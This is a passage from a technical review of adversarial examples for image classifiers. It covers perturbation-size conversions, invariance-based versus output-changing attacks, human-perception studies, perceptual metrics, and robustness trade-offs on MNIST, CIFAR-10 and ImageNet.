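An evolutionary algorithm varies codes of 4,096 numbers, and a separate network generates a picture from each code. The algorithm ranks first the pictures that no other picture beats on both goals. It can measure the difference between pictures in the pixels or at an inner layer. Because it needs only the measured activations and no gradients, experimenters could also use it on living neurons.

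In the main test, Tausani and colleagues used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each reference image had been generated by an earlier program, XDREAM, to activate the unit strongly. The adversarial images lowered the activation by 111% on average, to below zero, at an L2 distance of 72 from the reference. The invariant images lowered it by 34% at a distance of 271. The activation therefore fell about 12 times as fast per unit of distance in the adversarial search, which is consistent with that search following the gradient and the invariant search avoiding it.

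Neither set exactly fits the earlier definition of an attack. An L2 distance of 72 means that each pixel value changed by almost a fifth of the brightness range on average, far above the usual budgets. The changes were visible and meaningful, so a person might no longer see a cup either. The distance is so large partly because the network was robust and partly because the goal was to silence the unit, which is harder than changing the label.

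An output-preserving search finds both useful and harmful invariances, and only a human judge can tell them apart. When the algorithm maximized the difference in pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it maximized the difference at a middle layer, it mostly changed texture and colour, and at a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or showed several objects instead of one. Some of these changes shouldn't affect the output. For example, a good classifier should keep its answer when a cup is seen from the other side.

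### An attack on image encoders

Many developers now build an image classifier by downloading a public encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into features, and training a small classifier on top of it for their own task. Feature matching doesn't need labels, so an attacker with a copy of the encoder can alter a picture to bring its features close to those of a chosen picture without knowing what the developer's classifier does. The classifier will then probably give both pictures the same label.

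*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods, and on CLIP, a much larger encoder trained on pictures and text. In most tests, more than 95% of the altered pictures received the chosen picture's label. The average success rate was lowest, at 61%, when the attacker prepared the attack with CIFAR-10 pictures and the developer's classifier sorted photographs of animals. Training the encoder further for the developer's task gave little protection in most cases. Lei and colleagues suggest that this training barely changes the encoder's weights, so the attacker's copy still predicts its features well.

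## How large the perturbations are, and when a change stops being small

Papers on these attacks give perturbation sizes in several units, such as brightness levels, root mean square distortions and steps on a network's own input scale. On a common scale, most output-changing perturbations are small and most output-preserving ones are large. But replacing the main object in a photograph can be no larger a change on that scale than adding invisible noise, and some changes within the usual size limits alter what people see.

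### Converting the sizes

If each of n values changes by at most e, the squares of the changes add up to at most n × e², so the L2 length is at most e × √n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a budget of e = 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. The fast gradient sign method reaches this limit because it changes every value by the full budget, except where clipping reduces the change. Attacks that leave some values nearly unchanged stay below the limit.

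Multiplying a root mean square distortion by √n also converts it to a length, but this gives the perturbation's actual length rather than an upper limit. Szegedy and colleagues needed average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14 on MNIST, and multiplying by √784 = 28 gives lengths of 1.6 to 3.9. The paper gives the distortion formula only for MNIST, but if they measured photographs the same way and at 224 by 224 pixels, their 0.0065 on AlexNet becomes 0.0065 × 388 = 2.5.

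The budget of 0.007 for a photograph in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is one 8-bit step, which is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale. The paper's CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 has no simple conversion to that scale because it applies to preprocessed images.

For comparison, an invariance-based attack on MNIST changes 25.9 pixels on average, each by at most 1, so its average L2 length is at most √25.9 ≈ 5.1. In the table, "up to" marks a limit, and other numbers are measured sizes. The ImageNet conversions assume a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

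| Attack | Dataset | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | MNIST | not reported | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | not reported | about 2.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | MNIST | 0.25 | up to 7.0 |
| Fast gradient sign | ImageNet | 0.004 | up to 1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | MNIST | not reported | 1.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | CIFAR-10 | not reported | 0.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | ImageNet | not reported | 0.32 |
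| PGD, usual budget | MNIST | 0.3 | up to 8.4 |
| PGD, usual budget | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | up to 1.74 |
| PGD, usual budget | ImageNet | 0.016 | up to 6.1 |
| Feature matching, measured from the source | ImageNet | 0.039 | up to 15.2 |
| Level Set Traversal, measured from the target | ImageNet | 0.046 | 3.1 |
| Redrawing a digit (invariance-based) | MNIST | up to 1 | up to 5.1 |
| Replacing an object | ImageNet | not reported | 19 and 22 |

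L2 lengths from different datasets are not directly comparable. A length of 1.6 on a digit image is a root mean square change of 15 brightness levels per pixel, while 2.5 on a photograph is less than 2 levels per color value.

The usual test budgets are also much larger than the smallest changes that fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the L2 length that a budget of 8/255 allows, and on ImageNet it is about a twentieth of the length that 4/255 allows.

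Even experts can exceed a budget by mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, examined the code of an attack on a defence that Fort had helped design. Each round of the attack kept its change within 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range, after 20. The attackers had reported that the defence's accuracy fell almost to zero, but they acknowledged the error. With the correct budget, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, though for a stronger version of the defence.

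### The class-changing distance

In symbols, Tramèr and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the class-changing distance of a picture x with true label y as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥,

where O is the oracle and ⊥ is the garbage class. Nobody can compute this distance exactly, because that would require a person's judgement on every possible change. However, any single change that gives the picture a new class sets an upper limit on it.

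Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objects in two ImageNet photographs using surprisingly small perturbations. They changed a goldfinch to a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19 from the original, and a hermit crab to a strawberry at a distance of 22. When they instead added random noise of the same L2 size to each original photograph, the noise was imperceptible. An L2 limit of 22 therefore allows both a change that a classifier should ignore and one that it should respond to.

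The replacement produces a small L2 distance because it affects only a small part of the picture. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports that two ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are typically about 130 apart in L2, which is a root mean square difference of 0.335 per value. If an attacker replaces a patch of 33 by 33 pixels with unrelated content that differs by the same amount per value, the L2 distance is 0.335 × √3,267 ≈ 19. The patch covers only 2% of the picture, but that may be enough to hide a small bird. Noise with the same L2 norm, spread over the whole picture, changes every value by about 12 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the problem arises in any dataset with small objects.

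L-infinity has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of that size does not have this effect. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another.

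### Distances between classes in standard datasets

We can also estimate how much room a budget leaves by measuring how close pictures of different classes come to each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched for the nearest training picture with a different label for each training picture and each test picture. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distances they found. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

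| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture | Budget in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures exclude a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

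Every distance between classes is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't turn two pictures of different classes into the same picture. A classifier could therefore resist every attack on these pictures by assigning each attacked picture to the class of the nearest original. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacked picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class. This also holds for the more common MNIST budget of 0.3, because twice that, 0.6, is still less than the distance between classes. With a budget of 0.4, it fails for the closest training pictures.

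To check that a neural network could learn such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one on the CIFAR-10 test pictures as well. It labelled 99.99% of them correctly under attack. This showed that a network can keep the original label throughout the perturbation budget for nearly every picture, though it was not a fair test of generalization because the network had already seen the test pictures.

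However, these distances are only upper limits on the class-changing distance, because the nearest picture in a dataset is usually much further away than the nearest possible picture of another class. They therefore do not show that the original label is still correct throughout the budget. This is especially clear in MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. Two different digits almost always have some pixel where one is black and the other is white, so the L-infinity distance between them is close to 1. A person can still read a digit drawn in grey strokes of brightness 0.3, but MNIST contains no such digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain the pictures their invariance-based attack produces, because MNIST's digits are also centred and straightened.

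### Do people respond to small perturbations?

People can notice perturbations at the usual budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey on whether people notice perturbations. The paper's example of a highly perturbed image is changed by 8/255, and its example of a change that may be difficult to detect is 1/255. But a person who notices a change may still give the image the same label.

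Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether perturbations designed for networks also influence people. In three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people compared two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the attack might push one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people chose which looked more like a cat. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels.

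If the perturbations had no effect, people would have chosen the "cat" copy half the time. With perturbations limited to 2 levels, their choices matched the attack's target 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect that grew with the size of the perturbation. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched the target 85.3% of the time.

The effect was a slight preference rather than a change of class. When people classified single altered pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to tell cats from dogs at 32 levels, again without a time limit. People made errors 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were flipped upside down, which removes most of their effect on networks.

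Gaziv and colleagues found a much stronger effect with perturbations from adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

At an L2 length of 30, perturbations from the robust network trained at length 3 changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from the ordinary network had very little effect. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category at the same L2 length had no effect. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters for people as well as for networks, and a robust network can be used to find directions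 that affect people.

Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief display doesn't explain the result. A more serious limitation is that people had to choose one of nine options and couldn't answer "none of these", so some of the 90% may have been guesses about pictures that no longer showed anything clear. The targeted result is better evidence of a new class, since people agreed with the attacker's choice far more often than chance would explain. The effect also begins well below 30, as people chose the target category more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9. That length is less than the 15.2 that the feature-matching attack allows, but more than the usual ImageNet budget of 6.1.

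Adversarially trained (robust) networks share some of people's sensitivities, but their class boundaries are in different places. On pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to make robust networks and people disagree, the networks matched people's answers no more often than chance. People found these pictures fairly clear, since the majority answer of the other people predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Seventeen other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

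### People's answers on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct check of a standard budget. The team trained the CIFAR-10 model that leads RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack, with its usual budget of 8/255, fooled this model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. GPT-4 and three members of the team then labelled those attacked pictures and rated their confidence as high or low.

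Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures (about 280), most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these deceptive. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

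A deceptive picture has a new class, so the class-changing distance of its original must be below 8/255. An ambiguous picture belongs to the garbage class, which the definition of that distance excludes, but its original label is no longer a fair standard either.

Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. They extrapolated from the results that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training pictures. This is close to the human estimate, which suggests that invalid pictures limit robust accuracy, although both estimates are rough. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

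The study has obvious weaknesses. Its three human raters belonged to the research team, and the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, with some hard to recognize even before the attack. On average, the raters labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, so they also mislabelled some originals. Still, every rater who labelled both versions did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones.

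Fort later saw the same effect on CIFAR-100 in an informal demonstration. With a perturbation of at most 8/255, an attack made the defended model label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. Two pictures are too few to show how common such cases are, but they suggest the problem isn't specific to one model.

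### What perceptual metrics offer

A perceptual metric is a distance designed to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures are. Modern perceptual metrics compare a neural network's features instead of pixels. LPIPS uses the features of AlexNet, and DreamSim combines three larger networks. In the simplest version, the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The distance is √(1 − similarity).

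A perceptual metric such as LPIPS can separate cases that a norm barely distinguishes. Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran Level Set Traversal on two adversarially trained networks. The resulting pictures differed from their targets by 0.746 in L-infinity for a ResNet-50 and by 0.821 for a DeiT-S. People could hardly see the difference in the ResNet-50 pictures, but traces of the source picture were visible in the DeiT-S ones. The LPIPS distance was 0.057 for the ResNet-50 and nearly four times as large, 0.219, for the DeiT-S.

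Researchers test a perceptual metric by showing people a reference picture and two others, asking which is more like the reference, and checking whether the metric agrees. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for the CLIP encoder on the NIGHTS dataset. CLIP's features agreed with people on 85.1% of the comparisons, but agreement fell to 0.0% when an attacker changed the reference picture by up to 4/255. Because an invisible change can reverse the metric's judgments, it is not a safe way to decide whether a change is small.

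Adversarial training raised agreement to 91.1% on unaltered pictures and 71.8% under attack. The improvement on unaltered pictures is unusual, since robust classifiers normally lose accuracy there. On BAPPS, another dataset, which compares small, distorted patches of pictures, agreement under attack was only 20.3%. Croce and colleagues also used the robust metric to find unsafe pictures by their similarity to known examples. Its accuracy was 75% against attacks of 8/255 meant to make unsafe pictures pass as safe, while the other metrics stayed below 40%.

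These metrics depend on a network's features, so feature matching attacks them directly. A metric built on the layer that Sabour and colleagues attacked would usually rate their altered photograph as more like the guide than like its own source, although people see it as more like the source.

If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to build a perfect classifier, which would give each new picture the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself. Imperfect perceptual metrics can still improve on pixel norms.

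### How far the difference in size holds

Output-preserving attacks on photographs make much larger changes when the change is measured from the picture whose output they preserve. Level Set Traversal ends about 3 from its target in L2 distance. Photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the result is roughly 40 times as far from its source as from its target. With feature matching, the altered picture stays within about 15 of its source but is typically over 100 from the guide, the picture whose features it matches. Whether these changes count as small or large therefore depends mostly on which picture they are measured from.

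The difference in size also looks larger than it is because the attacks have different goals. Attacks such as L-BFGS search for the smallest change that alters the label, while Level Set Traversal continues until it has replaced almost the whole picture. A fairer comparison would use the smallest change that alters people's answers. On ImageNet, this can be as low as 19 for a small object, which is far below 130 but still about three times what the usual budget allows.

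On MNIST, which attack makes the larger change depends on the norm. The invariance-based changes average at most 5.1 in L2, whereas an output-changing attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can reach 8.4. A few complete pen strokes can be smaller in L2 than a faint change to every pixel, but they are larger in L-infinity because they turn black pixels white.

On CIFAR-10, the range of perturbation sizes that change a network's answer overlaps the range that changes people's, even in L-infinity. For the roughly 280 deceptive pictures, a change of 8/255 was enough to alter both. Bartoldson and colleagues checked only pictures whose label the network had changed. If people read any of the other 7,371 attacked pictures as another class, those would be invariance-based failures, which their check would have missed.

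Researchers know less about people's thresholds for output-preserving changes in general. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large perturbations that leave a model's label unchanged, notes that earlier work had measured how people's answers vary with perturbation size, but not for this kind of perturbation.

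## Whether resisting one attack exposes a model to the other

On MNIST, training a model to resist output-changing attacks makes it more likely to keep its old label when the digit itself has changed. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this must happen in any task once the model is trained to resist changes larger than those needed to alter the true class. The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Training against large changes causes problems there too, but robust networks are also sensitive to more of the changes that people notice than ordinary networks are.

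### The argument

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* bases its argument on the mismatch between norms and human judgement. An image from another class may be closer to the original, in the chosen norm, than some images from the same class. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel usually changes more than 20 pixels but leaves it a 3.

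Suppose that 20 pixels is the class-changing distance for this 3, and that a defender trains a model to keep its label within an L0 budget:

- With a budget of 19 pixels, the 5 and the shifted 3 are both outside the budget. Nothing in the training objective requires the model to label the shifted 3 correctly, so the model may still be too sensitive.
- A budget large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5. A model that keeps its label throughout this budget has to label the 5 as "3", so it is too invariant.

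A defence that keeps the label constant within a large enough norm budget must make a mistake. With a small budget, a mistake is possible but not certain, because the model might still label shifted digits correctly for another reason, such as having seen them in training. The argument can't apply to every possible classifier, since people label both pictures correctly, but it does apply to defences that rely on keeping the label constant within a norm budget.

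*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* points out that the two weaknesses can also be independent in linear models. The earlier model multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1. Lowering the 10 to 1 would make the model less sensitive to the first pixel without making it respond any less to the second.

### Would a better distance help?

A distance that matched human judgement perfectly would remove the trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, a classifier could label every picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, the distance between two pictures can be defined as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't, which always puts pictures of the same class closer together than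 pictures of different classes.

Researchers can't first find the perfect distance and then use it to train a robust classifier, because the distance would already solve the classification task.

### Redrawing digits within a budget

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes that alter what people see. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models could resist large changes in several norms, and many researchers considered it nearly solved.

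Their L0 attack looks for a similar training image of another class and copies only the strokes that matter:

1. Take all training images with a different label, and rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. These changes should not alter the digit.
2. Choose the resulting image that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
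3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of the brightness range, and sort them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the original, which gives several candidate images.
5. Use a generative network, trained to produce digits of a given class, to pick the candidate that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

In one example, the original is an 8 and the nearest image is a 3. The differences form three clusters, so there are eight combinations of clusters. Only one cluster is needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Leaving out unneeded clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. The process takes minutes per image.

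The L-infinity attack is simpler. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards it by up to the budget. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered test images, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The table counts an image only if it passed the 70% threshold for a new label.

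| Attack | Images given a new label by people |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

For the L0 attack, people agreed on the original label for 34 of the 100 images. The paper also counts 18 images without a consensus, which would bring the total to 107, so at least one of these counts is wrong.

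At a budget of 0.4, the hand-drawn attack worked on 88% of digits and the automated attack on 37%, so the automated attack misses many digits that a person can redraw. At the usual budget of 0.3, even the hand-drawn attack worked on only about a quarter of digits.

### How the models labelled the redrawn digits

Tramèr and colleagues gave the successful images to six models and counted how often each model's output matched the new label people gave. The table compares these results with the models' accuracy under output-changing attacks. ABS and Binary-ABS classify a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

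| Model | Accuracy under L0 attack, 25 pixels | Agreement with people, L0 | Accuracy under L-infinity attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse, a defence against L0 changes | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
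| PGD training, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, L2 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. The two models that best resisted L-infinity changes of 0.3 never gave the new label at that budget. The pattern is less regular for L0, where Binary-ABS was the most resistant model but agreed with people more often than two others. The L-infinity percentages are based on few images, because only about 20 of the automated images at 0.3 changed people's answers.

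The undefended model agreed with people on only a third of those images, so ordinary training also leaves a lot of excess invariance. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the model's label as well as people's.

Because the six models differ in many ways besides their robustness, Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks of one design with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people about the redrawn digits. A network trained at 0.2 had little resistance to output-changing attacks at 0.3, with only 6% accuracy, but it was still more invariant than an undefended network and missed more digits redrawn at 0.3. Even training at 0.1 had this effect.

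They also tested a model that was proven to keep the original test label on at least 87% of MNIST images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On all 100 images from the automated attack at that budget, including failed attempts, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-drawn images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is still valid, because it covers only whether the model keeps the original label, even if the change has made that label wrong. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-drawn ones, so a model that always kept the original label would agree with them about as often as this one did.

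### Overly robust features

Models that ignore changes of class within their perturbation budget still do reasonably well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with "overly robust features", patterns that predict the label in a dataset and survive large perturbations but do not define the class for people. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it is a weak clue for digits in general. It also withstands pixel changes of 0.4, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

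They build a simple task in which the effect is exact. Each input has a true class of +1 or −1 and the following features:

- The first feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class.
- The second feature is +1 or −1. In the world at large it matches the class barely more often than chance, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches about 95% of the time.
- Each of the remaining d features carries a very weak signal of average size 1/√d, buried in noise.

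A classifier that uses only the second feature has 95% accuracy on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. But a change of 0.6 to the first feature turns +0.5 into −0.1, which reverses the true class while the classifier's output stays the same. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.99 can do this to every input.

The most accurate classifier on the dataset also uses the many weak features. With d = 10,000, each has an average of +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the class, so shifting them all by 0.02 can give them the averages of the wrong class. These are the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Ordinary training on this dataset can therefore make a classifier too sensitive, while robust training can make it too invariant.

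Overly robust features may also explain why training at 0.1 already made networks miss more redrawn digits. The budget argument doesn't show that mistakes are unavoidable at such a small budget, but training may still move a network towards robust features that are not part of the digit's shape.

If the problem is a misleading feature, varying that feature in the training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted slightly, then altered within an L-infinity limit. As the limit grew, training a network to keep the original label became harder. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the redrawn digits, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

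### Ordinary budgets and larger pictures

The strongest results come from MNIST at a budget of 0.4, which is larger than usual. Digits are also unusually easy to turn into other digits, because a single stroke can be enough. Whether the trade-off matters for photographs depends on how often a change within the usual budgets can turn a photograph into one of another class.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 8/255 occasionally change the class people see, as in the roughly 280 deceptive pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found. The network changed its answer along with people on these pictures, so they aren't invariance failures. But a network with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the original label, which is now wrong, on all 280. The leading network's robust accuracy is still far below the level at which such errors become unavoidable.

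Problems appear sooner in training with larger perturbation budgets. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, although ordinary adversarial training would still label it "frog". They compared four training methods at 8/255 and 16/255. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5 to 16 percentage points. Two of the methods were also less accurate under 16/255 attacks when trained at 16/255 than when trained at 8/255. Conflicting labels may explain some of this, but a larger budget also makes the task harder when every label is correct.

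Robust training appears to make little difference against attacks that preserve the output when the change to the image has no upper limit. Ali Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reverses the usual attack by keeping the loss for the correct label low while forcing the image to stay at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an L2 distance of 16 with the model still about 100% confident in the original label. None of the defences tested, including adversarial training, reduced the attack's success, and accuracy under ordinary attacks had practically no correlation with resistance to this one.

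This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because the attack already succeeds almost every time, so its success rate could barely rise even if a defence made the model more vulnerable. Many of the pictures also look like coloured noise, so they belong in the garbage class. Only five people took part in the human test.

### Why robust models can have better features

Feature-matching attacks seem to contradict the trade-off, because they work less well on robust networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of ResNet-50, one normally and one to resist small L2 changes. They then altered a source photograph until its features in the last layer before the logits approached those of a target.

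The resulting image often still looked like the source for the ordinary network, but it looked like the target for the robust network, even when the search began from random noise or the target belonged to no class in the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the distance from the source, they could match the ordinary network's features with a small change, but could not closely match the robust network's features until the limit was far larger than its training budget. Even under a tight limit, traces of the target appeared in the image.

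Feather and colleagues also found that people recognize the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily. Tausani and colleagues found the same for images that keep a single unit's activation steady, although some of what an L2-trained network ignored was still specific to that network. Training with L-infinity attacks produced more interpretable images than training with L2 attacks.

These findings are compatible with the MNIST results because they concern different parts of the network. Engstrom and colleagues matched a whole layer of features, whereas Tramèr and colleagues compared only the final label. A robust network's features may respond to the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5 while the logit for 3 remains the highest. Level Set Traversal, which preserves only the confidence in one class, gives an example with photographs, where a robust ResNet-50 kept its original label for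 near-copies of the target image.

The training budgets also differ. A small L2 budget on photographs rarely allows an image to become a recognizable picture of another class, so training with it mostly teaches the network to ignore changes that people also ignore. The MNIST budget of 0.4 does allow this for most digits, so training with it teaches the network to ignore changes that people notice.

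### A loss against excess invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues tried to reduce excess invariance directly. In their invertible network, ordinary cross-entropy training had left class information in the values the classifier did not use.

Their independence cross-entropy loss adds a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the unused values. The two networks train against each other:

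- The second classifier adjusts its weights to predict the class as well as it can.
- The main network adjusts its weights so that the logits predict the class and the second classifier fails.

If the second classifier can learn nothing about the class from the unused values, all the information about the class must be in the logits, because an invertible network loses no information. An attacker can then no longer change the digit by changing only the unused values. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits keep this information when the data change, provided that the change doesn't make the unused values more informative, either alone or in combination with the logits.

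With the new loss, replacing the unused values in the metameric sampling attack on MNIST changed a digit's style but no longer its class.

Another test added an easy clue to the training digits and removed it afterwards. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left edge revealed the class. Without that pixel, an ordinary ResNet mislabelled 73.8% of the digits, the invertible network with ordinary cross-entropy 57.1%, and the same network with the new loss 34.7%. In another version, each class had its own background texture in training, and the test digits had random textures. The error rates, in the same order, were 87.8%, 73.7% and 60.0%. The new loss therefore reduces the network's reliance on the clue, but the network still relies on it heavily.

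### Training against both attacks

Jacobsen and colleagues did not report how the new loss affects resistance to small output-changing attacks. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of resistance in networks trained on both kinds of image. They used MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3, and 500 digits redrawn by Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack. They tested resistance to invariance-based attacks on 100 hand-drawn digits.

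The labels turned out to matter a great deal. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network with the labels that the attack algorithm assigned, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They therefore asked ten people to label the redrawn digits and used the most common answer. The table shows the results with those labels:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD | Redrawn digits |
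|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then redrawn digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training a network on one kind of image and then the other partly erased what it had learned first. A network trained on both at once was a compromise, less accurate under PGD than one trained only with PGD and less accurate on redrawn digits than one trained ordinarily. If an attacker mixed the two kinds of image, the network trained on both at once would have the highest overall accuracy when redrawn digits made up between 43% and 90% of the total.

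Accuracy fluctuated during training, and after 923 rounds the network reached 87% under PGD and 76% on redrawn digits. Both are close to the best result in their columns, but choosing a favorable round probably overstates the method's performance. Each percentage also comes from only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiment suggests that much of the trade-off on MNIST is avoidable, although no network exceeded the 80% that ordinary training achieved on redrawn digits.

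Labelling altered photographs by hand would take far more work. Addepalli and colleagues avoid it on CIFAR-10 by generating two kinds of altered picture that should differ in whether people's answer changes. Up to 12/255, they use ordinary adversarial training. From there to 16/255, they alternate between two kinds of training round:

- In one round, the attack also keeps the perceptual distance LPIPS small, so that the picture should still look like the original. The network learns to give the answer it gives for the unaltered picture.
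- In the other, an ordinary attack on the network produces pictures that may look partly like another class. The network learns a blend of its answers for the original and for a version with the same or a larger budget.

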